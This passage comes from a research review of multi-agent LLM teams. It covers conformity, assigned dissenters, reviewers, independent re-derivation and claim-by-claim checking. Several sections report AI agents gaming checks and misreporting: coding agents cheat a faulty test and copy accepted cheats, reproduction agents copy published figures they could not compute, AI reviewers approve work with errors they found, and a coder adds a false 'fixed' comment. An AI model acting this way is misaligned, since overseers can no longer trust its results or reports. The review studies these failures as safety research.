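An agent may also change its answer just because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from conformity in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone. On 1,040 questions where the copies had disagreed, each copy then answered again in three separate runs. It saw nothing from the other copies in one run, their answers in another, and their answers and reasoning in the third.

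In 37% of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing anything from the other agents. When it saw their answers, it changed its own in 47% of cases, but in 55% of those cases it had also changed its answer in the run without them. A study that only compares answers before and after a discussion would therefore greatly overstate conformity.

In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29%), it switched to a colleague's answer after seeing it. Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Among the agents that started out wrong and kept their answer when alone, about half had no colleague with the right answer, so switching to a colleague's answer could not have corrected them.

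In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four colleagues were right:

| Colleagues with the right answer | Agent ended up right |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A lone dissenter with the right answer raised accuracy by only 8 percentage points, while a second added another 47. An assigned dissenter is usually alone too, and may be wrong.

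### Asking every agent for honesty

Mansuri and colleagues tested team-wide instructions on nine models. In their main task, five agents choose between two job candidates. An ordinary agent sees four findings in favour of the weaker candidate and three in favour of the stronger one, but five such agents together hold eight for the weaker candidate and eleven for the stronger. In some teams, up to three members have enough evidence to choose correctly alone. In each of three rounds, every agent recommends a candidate and can reveal one of its own findings.

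One version of the instructions asked for honest answers and added, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." A second gave no such advice. A third told agents to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and warned that the team's cohesion would count in their evaluation. Agents asked for honest answers went along with the majority less often, and their teams gained more from discussion. Agents told to defer went along with it more often, and their teams gained less.

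Models that reason at length before they answer withheld dissent less often than the others, but when they went along with the majority, they more often gave its answer in private too. This private agreement lowers the withholding rate at which a right minority dies out, and these models still stayed above that rate under all three instructions. Switching reasoning off, or to the lowest available setting for one model, raised the gain from discussion in all six models tested. The task fixed how many agents started out right, so reasoning couldn't improve the first answers, as it would on many ordinary questions. The result is therefore a weak argument for switching reasoning off in general.

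Reasoning agents also held their teams back because they tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive evidence but used it less well. Telling agents to reveal findings against their own answer might help more than telling them to disagree, but none of the three versions included that instruction.

Mansuri and colleagues also used software to replace each agent's public answer with its private one. This increased the gain from discussion for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. In the other three, public and private answers already matched, so there was no withheld dissent. But the model writes its private answer too, and the traces that Ni and Zou found might exist even when both answers agree.

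### Forbidding agents to follow the majority

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, used a much stronger instruction. They warned agents that malicious agents might spread wrong answers. Each agent had to name specific errors in the others' reasoning, could not use the majority's opinion as a reason to change its answer, and had to keep that answer if it couldn't tell whether the others were right.

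The researchers also replaced the final majority vote with a score that covers every round. An answer gains points whenever an agent gives it, gains more when an agent switches to it, and loses points when an agent abandons it. They tested the instruction and the score separately on teams of mostly older Qwen models. The two columns may not cover the same tests, so the useful comparisons are within each column:

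| Instruction and decision rule | Accuracy after one exchange | Accuracy after two |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction, majority vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Anti-conformity instruction, majority vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary instruction, score | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Anti-conformity instruction, score | 64.4% | 70.4% |

With a majority vote, the instruction to disagree made little difference. The score added six to nine points, but some of that gain may have little to do with dissent. The score partly counts independent votes, because it gives answers from before the discussion twice the weight of answers from the first exchange.

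The average effect is small, but the effects on individual tests were larger and went in both directions. After two exchanges with a majority vote, the instruction raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70% on one set of arithmetic problems, but lowered it by five points on both a harder mathematics test and a cryptography test. Each test had only 80 questions, so a five-point change is four questions.

One published example shows how an order to find errors can lead an agent to invent them. The task was to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG", in which every letter has moved three places along the alphabet. An agent given the ordinary instruction accepted its colleagues' correct answer, "encrypted word". An agent given the anti-conformity instruction objected that the second word should also be "encrypted", though it still chose the right option in the end.

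Hao and colleagues tested a similar instruction, and their results show more clearly why accuracy barely moves. They picked the fifth of cases in which an agent seemed most likely to adopt another agent's answer, and told those agents to judge independently. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, but switches from wrong to right also fell, by 2.1 points. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +2.0.

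The instruction to resist colleagues raised accuracy by nearly 15 points in a selected group of agents that had started out right and were at high risk of giving in. But the researchers needed the answer key to find those agents. Without some check on who is right, the instruction helps agents keep wrong answers as well as correct ones.

### One agent that objects

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) assigned one agent in a medical team to object. They called it the catfish agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps the sardines moving. A moderator sorts each question by difficulty. On questions of medium difficulty, agents playing medical specialists give their first diagnoses separately and then discuss them. The catfish agent looks for weak arguments and agreement without discussion, and the faster the others agree, the more forcefully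 it objects. It can also comment before the moderator makes the final decision.

The table shows results with GPT-4o on hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A discussion of a medium-difficulty question counts as "silent" if no agent responded to the initial diagnoses. The total varies because the moderator sorted the questions again each time.

| Team | Accuracy | Silent discussions |
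|---|---|---|
| No dissenter | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Dissenter advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Dissenter takes part in the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, tone adjusted to the level of agreement | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The gain of 14 points is large, but the conditions favoured a dissenter. The questions were chosen to be difficult for language models, and the team without a dissenter got 64% of them wrong. Under the break-even rule from the model of withheld dissent, objecting to such a team does more good than harm if agents who reconsider end up right more than 36% of the time. They would have to be right much more often on routine questions that a team usually gets right. The accuracy figures are net results, so they don't show how many right answers the dissenter overturned.

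The catfish agent also differed from a devil's advocate because it could decide not to object. In one case of kidney disease, it objected that the team's treatment plan didn't deal with the patient's high blood pressure and proposed a drug that would. Later in the same case, it declined to intervene. This discretion makes it partly a reviewer, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that had to object every time.

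An earlier experiment, reported by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, allowed every agent to object. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. One team had an analyst, a coder and a tester. The researchers made the coder unreliable, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by using software to insert errors into its messages.

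They then tried two remedies. The "Challenger" was an addition to every agent's role that allowed it to challenge the messages it received. The "Inspector" was an extra agent that intercepted all messages and corrected errors in them. The table shows the share of 164 programming problems that the team solved:

| Coder | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
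| Told to make subtle mistakes | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted into its messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Letting agents object recovered more than 80% of the loss in both cases. The other agents ran on the same model as the coder and could probably have written the programs themselves, so they were well placed to recognise its mistakes. When the coder was reliable, adding the Challenger lowered the score by 1.6 points, or about three problems. That is a small loss if faulty messages are common, but the faults here were either inserted into every message the coder sent or produced by a role designed to make them.

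Letting agents object doesn't ensure that they look at the right evidence. Huang and colleagues found that a comment in a program could mislead agents in all six team designs they studied. In their example, an agent reported a bug. The coder left the bug in place but added a comment saying the line had been corrected, and the other agent then approved the program.

### A good argument for a wrong answer

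An agent that has to oppose the prevailing answer will argue for a wrong one whenever the team is right. Hao and colleagues tested something close to this. They presented an agent with a right answer as its own earlier one, and then showed it a single colleague who gave a wrong answer. The colleague either gave the answer alone or supported it with a plausible but false argument. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer:

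| Colleague's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer with a plausible argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary teams, because the researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. In about half of the cases, GPT-4o hadn't given the right answer itself. But the argument made the wrong answer more persuasive for all three models, by 17 to 31 points. A more capable devil's advocate could therefore do more damage on questions that the team has already answered correctly.

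### Warnings about a cheat

Agents can also object because they have found a fault. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested such warnings as part of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments show how cheating spreads among coding agents. They do not show how false beliefs spread, because an agent can copy a cheat without accepting any false claim.

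Each programming problem came with a test whose expected answer was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs. The record usually marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

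Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they were given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

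Copying then made cheating far more common. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

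An AI reviewer recognised the cheats but did not stop agents from copying them. It read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated. No comparison group had an empty record, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

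Warnings in the team chat worked better, as long as the record hadn't already marked the cheat as accepted. In these warnings, an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. The table combines several experiments:

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Cheat without a label, no warning | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Cheat without a label, one warning | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Cheat without a label, two warnings | 2 of 80 (3%) |
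| Accepted cheat, one warning | 82% |
| Accepted cheat, honest agent's note in the record | 78 of 84 (93%) |

The note in the last row appeared above the honest agent's program and explained why that agent had stopped. Without the note, 81 of 84 agents cheated, so the program alone made almost no difference. Honest examples without a warning could even increase cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

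Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. After three rounds, 30% of the other agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings.

The effect of seeing a cheat lasted within a conversation. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. On this evidence, starting with a fresh agent removes most of the influence, at least if the notes don't include the cheat.

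### From copied cheats to false beliefs

A cheat passes a test that every correct program fails, so an agent can copy it to pass even if the agent has worked out that the test is faulty. Most false claims offer no such benefit. A false note that the river records are in archive B, for example, spreads only if agents rely on it. The copying rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often agents adopt false claims.

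Agents who copied an accepted cheat often wrote that its earlier acceptance showed that it was permitted, although their own instructions still forbade it. Vaid found a similar pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe trained to detect statements that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is allowed, agents who saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those who saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The river team's writing agent similarly took a colleague's use of archive B as confirmation that archive B was current.

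If false claims spread in a similar way, a claim marked as rejected may keep spreading while it remains in the shared folder. Warnings should also reach the team before it records the claim as settled. Both ideas need testing with false claims, and Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats stops the copying.

Every warning in these experiments was true, and agents could in principle check it against the problem and its tests. A confident false warning might have stopped good work just as effectively. The results therefore support giving agents a channel for reporting faults they have found, but offer little support for making one agent object to everything.

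## Experiments with separate reviewers and independent re-derivation

The agents that objected or posted warnings in those experiments had read the team's work first, and most took part in its discussion. A developer can also use a checker that takes no part in the discussion, and decide what the checker sees.

### What to hide from a checker

| Hidden from the checker | What this prevents | What it costs |
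|---|---|---|
| The conversation that produced the work | Taking over the producer's reasoning | The checker doesn't know why the producer made a choice |
| The earlier answer | Steering towards that answer | The checker has to do the work again |
| The stated requirements | Checking only the listed points | The checker can overlook an unmet requirement |

*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research system whose critic sees the hypothesis, plan, experimental results and criteria, but not the conversation or the reasoning of the agent that produced them. Independent re-derivation also hides the earlier answer, which a reviewer has to see.

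Hiding a colleague's answer but not its reasoning may not be enough to keep an agent's check independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed agents a colleague's message with either the reasoning or the final answer line removed. In one Qwen model, the reasoning alone moved the agent's preference towards the colleague's answer about twice as far as the answer alone did. Telling agents to think carefully after reading the message may also come too late. When the Qwen agents changed their answer in a debate, the new answer could be read out before they had written any reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when they revised alone.

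Telling a reviewer how many errors to expect can also distort its review. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 for reporting the right number of errors in a passage. When the prompt gave the expected number, this score rose to 0.99, but its score for finding the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

Using a different model is a separate choice from withholding the conversation, since a fresh copy of the same model can work without the conversation and a model from another developer can read all of it.

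### A second review of the same work

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared ten kinds of review. A Claude model (Opus 4.6, according to the logs) wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. It then planted five errors in each piece, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, 150 in total. Four kinds of review used the same Claude model, and six used models from OpenAI or Google. Song ran each kind of review three times on every piece.

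The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its reported faults that matched a planted error:

| Reviewer | Saw only the work | Also saw the original request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Claude, original conversation | – | 27.1% |
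| Claude, original conversation, second review | – | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 didn't score significantly higher than a fresh Claude session that saw only the work. Only the second review in the original conversation differed significantly from that session, and it scored worse. The other reviewers may still differ in quality, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The fresh Claude session's score ranged from 23.7% to 37.2% over its three runs, which is wider than the spread of scores across the whole table.

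Hiding the request seemed to help three of the four reviewers, but the difference wasn't significant for Claude, and Song didn't test significance for the others. All the scores are low, partly because real faults that nobody had planted counted as false alarms.

The results also varied by kind of work, which the averages don't show. On the tutorials, all six outside reviews scored higher than all four Claude reviews. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest. Each kind had only ten pieces, so this is more a reason to test reviewers on one's own material than a general rule.

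Two reviewers with similar scores can still find different errors. Song therefore counted how many planted errors at least one of two reviews found, using reviewers that saw only the work. Because one GPT-5.4 review failed, the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 29 pieces:

| Two reviews by | Found in all 30 pieces | Found in 29 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | – |
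| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | – | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 points more than the two Claude reviews, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer rather than because the pair used two different models. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. If GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, replacing both Claude reviews would have helped too. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 10.3. Separating the two explanations would also require pieces written by GPT-5.4, so that each model reviews the other's writing.

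The first comparison may also be unfair to Claude. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. The program may have missed some correct findings in those reviews.

Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%, leaving 63 of the 150 errors that no reviewer found.

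### Accepting one's own family's mistakes

Some reviewers only have to accept or reject an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models in this role on nine sets of problems. They compared models that checked their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Suppose a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. The benefit of the checker is then

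verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right and 12 wrong answers, so 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the original 60%. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones instead, it accepts 24 wrong answers. Only 69% of accepted answers are right, and the gain falls to 9 points.

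Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Part of the difference in gains is probably because a strong model's own answers are mostly right, which leaves little to correct. When 95% of answers are right, checking can't raise accuracy by more than 5 points. Other families include weaker models, which leave more room for improvement. This limit doesn't explain why strong models accepted more wrong answers from their own family, though a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

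Lu and colleagues suspect another cause, which is that a model that has already checked its work may gain little from checking it again. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1 to 2% for older Llama and Qwen models. Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic, where a checker can test an answer by reasoning. A checker can't work out by reasoning alone which archive holds the river's current records.

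A reviewer can also find a fault and approve the work anyway. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. AI reviewers quoted wrong numbers in more than nine out of ten reviews, but lowered their score by at most about 3 points out of 100. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered the score by less than 10 points. A team that uses such a reviewer should act on the faults it lists and give little weight to its overall score.

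### Revising alone or in discussion

Agents can attempt the problem separately instead of judging finished work. In their main experiment, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of ten copies of one small model with and without discussion, as they did with mixed-model teams. In a third condition, the agents read solutions to unrelated problems instead of one another's answers.

| Model and test | One answer | Discussion | Unrelated solutions | No contact |
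|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral, multiple choice | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Agents without contact did better than agents in discussion in all six cases, though the two Llama differences weren't significant. For Qwen on mathematics, even solutions to other problems helped more than other agents' answers to the same problem. Comparing discussion with only the first column would have made it look responsible for a 33-point gain that Qwen agents also achieved alone.

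The agents without contact saw their own previous answers, so they were revising them in isolation rather than strictly re-deriving them. The discussion was also limited, since each agent saw at most 140 tokens of a colleague's reasoning. Showing agents fewer colleagues didn't solve the problem. With two colleagues instead of nine, Qwen agents on the mathematics test still gave the colleagues' most common answer 69% of the time, down from 73%, and discussion never did better than working alone.

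Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason why discussion may add so little. In their model, each agent holds points for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of its points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose each of five agents starts with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one.

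1. Each agent gives the right answer with probability 0.6, so on average three agents are right and two are wrong.
2. An agent that reads all five answers then has on average 6 + 3 = 9 points for the right answer, out of 15.
3. Its expected probability of being right is still 9/15 = 0.6.

A lucky first round with five right answers raises the probability to 11/15, and an unlucky one with none lowers it to 6/15. These changes cancel out on average, so the probability is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

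Voting helps in this example. The majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 67.5% of the time because all five agents have moved in the same direction.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that agents only count answers, so a good argument has no more effect than a bad one. The basic version also requires that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent it reads, which holds if all agents are copies of one model and read one another. If right answers persuade more than wrong ones, the expected probability of a right answer rises. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves this for agents that give more weight to confident peers, provided that confident agents are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided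 Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote if agents treat messages as evidence and at least one message strongly supports the truth.

Which assumption fits real models is therefore an empirical question. When Choi and colleagues ran debates on seven tests, the average accuracy of individual agents hardly changed from round to round. For a small Qwen model, the first vote scored 76.9% and a two-round debate scored 73.8%, with nearly all of the difference coming from one arithmetic test. For a Llama model, voting beat debate on five of the seven tests. But *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-4B gained from debate in every round, while Qwen2.5-3B gained little. The theorem is a useful default, but some newer models may well do better than it predicts.

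Discussion can also change how reliably agreement indicates a correct answer. Batra and colleagues ran debates among three copies of each of three models, with a control in which the agents revised alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved accuracy over a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than in the control.

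They also calculated how many independent votes the three agents were worth, using the formula that Kohli applied to nine models. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they revised alone. Three agents that agree after a long discussion therefore provide little more evidence than one. A developer who wants to use agreement as evidence should save the answers the agents gave before reading anything from one another.

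### Recomputing published results

Scientific papers allow a more realistic test, because an agent can try to reproduce a result from the original data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. The table shows how often the agents were right when they couldn't see the paper, when they could, and when the prompt also asked for results close to the published ones. Ten of the tasks were missing data or code, and the right response was to report this.

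| Agent and tasks | Without the paper | With the paper | With the paper, told to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Seeing the paper improved results slightly overall, because it helped the agents find their way through the files. But on the impossible tasks, agents sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. An agent that copies the answer it should be checking gives a false confirmation, which is worse than no check. Each percentage is based on only 30 attempts (ten tasks in three runs), so the exact values are uncertain.

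Agents with internet access can look up the answer, so the grading rules in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) do not credit a finding as independent if the agent had already read it in the source paper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a program removes a figure from a paper and an agent has to recreate it without seeing the original.

Rerunning the original code is only a partial re-derivation, because it repeats any mistake in the code. Starting without the code is more independent but much harder. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test with machine learning papers, found that agents reproduced considerably fewer results when the original code wasn't available.

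In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex reproduce a study of immigration and support for social policy, with and without its original code. With the code, both agents reproduced all 72 coefficients exactly. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact figures, but Claude Code matched the direction and statistical significance of 69% of the coefficients and Codex 78%. The original study's paper didn't mention several decisions, such as how to treat people who hadn't stated their income. Two careful derivations can therefore differ without either containing a mistake, and a team that treats every difference as an error will waste time on false alarms.

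The same researchers also had each agent analyse the data 20 times from scratch. When a prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. A second agent should therefore derive the conclusion as well as the estimates, and shouldn't know which conclusion the team hopes for.

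### Errors that come before the split

Re-derivation can only catch errors that arise after the two derivations separate. Suppose a shared source has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each agent has a 10% chance of making its own mistake. One agent's result is right with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. If two agents agree, and separate mistakes never happen to match, their result is right with probability 95%. Further agents that agree can't raise this probability, because they all used the same source.

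Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a failure of independent re-derivation in a comparison of two catalogues of satellites and other objects in orbit. Software computed seven counts twice, in Python from the source files and with database queries, and would stop if any pair differed. All seven pairs agreed, but three counts were wrong. For example, both methods counted 932 objects on which the catalogues disagreed about whether the object was still in orbit, when the correct number was about 220.

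Both programs had imported the same list of status codes that meant an object was gone, and treated every other code as "still in orbit". But some of the other codes marked events such as docking. One catalogue ended its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with another vehicle, and the other recorded its landing. The software counted this as a contradiction.

Reading the catalogue's documentation exposed the mistake and reduced the count to 261. That count was still wrong because the new version treated exploded and collided objects as gone, although many had later entries in a file the software never read. Rechecking the source helps only if the check covers all the relevant parts.

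People wrote that software, but AI agents might easily have made the same mistake. Rovai asked three models for an independent second check of the count, and 72 of the 75 programs they wrote repeated the error. Even when the prompt included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs repeated it. The models had seen the existing program, so the test shows what happens when a developer asks for an independent check without hiding the earlier derivation. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, by contrast, the programmers at least read the specification themselves.

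The wording of a question can also be a shared input. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain scan on which three of four models placed a lesion on the wrong side, because radiologists view such images with left and right reversed. Repeating the question produced the same answer, but asking for a description of the image without including the original question exposed the mismatch. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its own test cases but failed in use, because the model it was supposed to check had given it the wrong subproblems.

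A false notice can also mislead agents that work separately. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), sixteen agents searching separately for new materials all received a notice about the computing system that turned out to be false. Four of them abandoned working computations because of it before it was retracted a day later.

In the river case, a second agent would likewise repeat the error if it started from the old notice. It should get these inputs afresh:

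1. The original question about floods on the river. An instruction to "analyse the records in archive B" already contains the mistake.
2. The current location of the records, from the archives themselves instead of the project folder.
3. The list of files that each archive publishes. Rovai found a missing file of 354 objects by comparing such a list with the files the software had loaded.
4. The measurements, including the date of the latest one in each archive.
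5. The definitions of codes and units, from the archive's documentation. If a code marks a broken gauge, for example, an agent that guesses its meaning might read it as low water.

The second agent should also write its own analysis code, which it can test on a river whose flood trend is already known. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) reports that trying new methods first on solved problems uncovered a faulty library routine and a sign error.

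If the two agents then report different trends, they can compare their inputs in order until they find the first difference, instead of voting, which would end in a tie. Here the first difference would be the choice of archive, and the dates of the latest measurements would show which file is out of date.

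## Experiments with checking claims against tool outputs

Xie and colleagues built a thorough form of grounding, a software layer that screens every message before delivery and releases only those that pass.

### Checking a message claim by claim

A message can contain one false claim among several sound ones, so the layer checks each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims that can each be true or false.
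2. A small classifier compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record passes, and a claim that contradicts it fails. All others count as uncertain.
3. Depending on the setting, the layer looks up evidence for every uncertain claim, only for those from influential agents such as coordinators, or for none. A language model then judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
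4. If any claim fails, the layer holds back the message and returns it to its author with the contradicting evidence. After a limited number of rewrites, it removes the claims that still fail and sends the rest.
5. Claims that are still uncertain go out with a warning label and stay out of the confirmed record.

The search agent's note about archive B would start as uncertain. The strictest setting could return the note if it had access to both archives. The lightest setting would label the note and send it on. The writing agent's later "confirmation" would then still count as uncertain, because repeating a claim doesn't add it to the confirmed record.

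The second step has to be cautious, because a false claim that passes it skips the evidence check. On a small set of human-labelled claims, the classifier wrongly passed 2.3% of those that didn't follow from the record, while GPT-4o-mini passed 20.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 claims, which would mean 1 mistake for the classifier and 9 for GPT-4o-mini.

### How far an error spread without the layer

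Xie and colleagues first measured how far the outdated notice spread without the layer, in teams of three or four agents. It reached every agent in all but one framework, where it reached 89% of them on average. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, and those agents relied on the notice too.

The researchers put the notice in the first agent's instructions, which models usually follow. The experiment therefore shows how easily an error spreads once one agent has accepted it, but not how often an agent would accept such a notice from an ordinary file.

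In teams with a hub layout, errors spread much further from the coordinator than from a worker. On LangGraph, an error planted at the coordinator reached 100% infection, compared with 9.7% for one planted at a worker. On CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A coordinator's context also lasts for the whole task, whereas a worker's errors disappear with its context unless it passes them on. If a team can't check every claim, it makes sense to start with those the coordinator is about to use or send out.

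Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the error. An average of 1.0 rounds had been affected when they corrected it at the second step, and 3.9 when they corrected it at the sixth. The difference mostly reflects the longer wait, because the measure counts the faulty material that had built up, not whether the correction worked.

### Results with the layer

The researchers then tested the layer on one framework for each layout. Teams worked on data analysis, mathematics and science questions, and in each run they received one false message, which was either plain or one of two versions designed to be persuasive. Without the layer, the teams mostly ignored the plain version, but the persuasive ones corrupted the final result in 77 to 100% of runs, depending on the framework and task.

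The table compares the layer with three other methods. The last column is an average over the two persuasive messages, which are the harder test:

| Method | Avoided the error | Usable result without the error | Same, persuasive messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 6% |
| A guard accepts or rejects whole messages | 79% | 11% | 1% |
| Software restricts which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 2% |
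| Claim checking, uncertain claims only labelled | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Claim checking, evidence for influential agents' claims | 93% | 91% | 89% |
| Claim checking, evidence for all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 91% |

Self-review was almost useless against the persuasive messages. Most of its 32% rate of avoiding the error came from the plain message, which teams tended to ignore anyway. Teams with the guard avoided the error far more often, but the guard replaced each rejected message with a placeholder, and the teams then rarely finished the task. Removing single claims instead of whole messages let the work continue.

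To find out which parts of the layer mattered, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of the layer | Avoided the error |
|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% |
| Without screening and evidence checks | 14.4% |
| Without blocking or returning messages | 3.1% |
| No layer | 2.2% |

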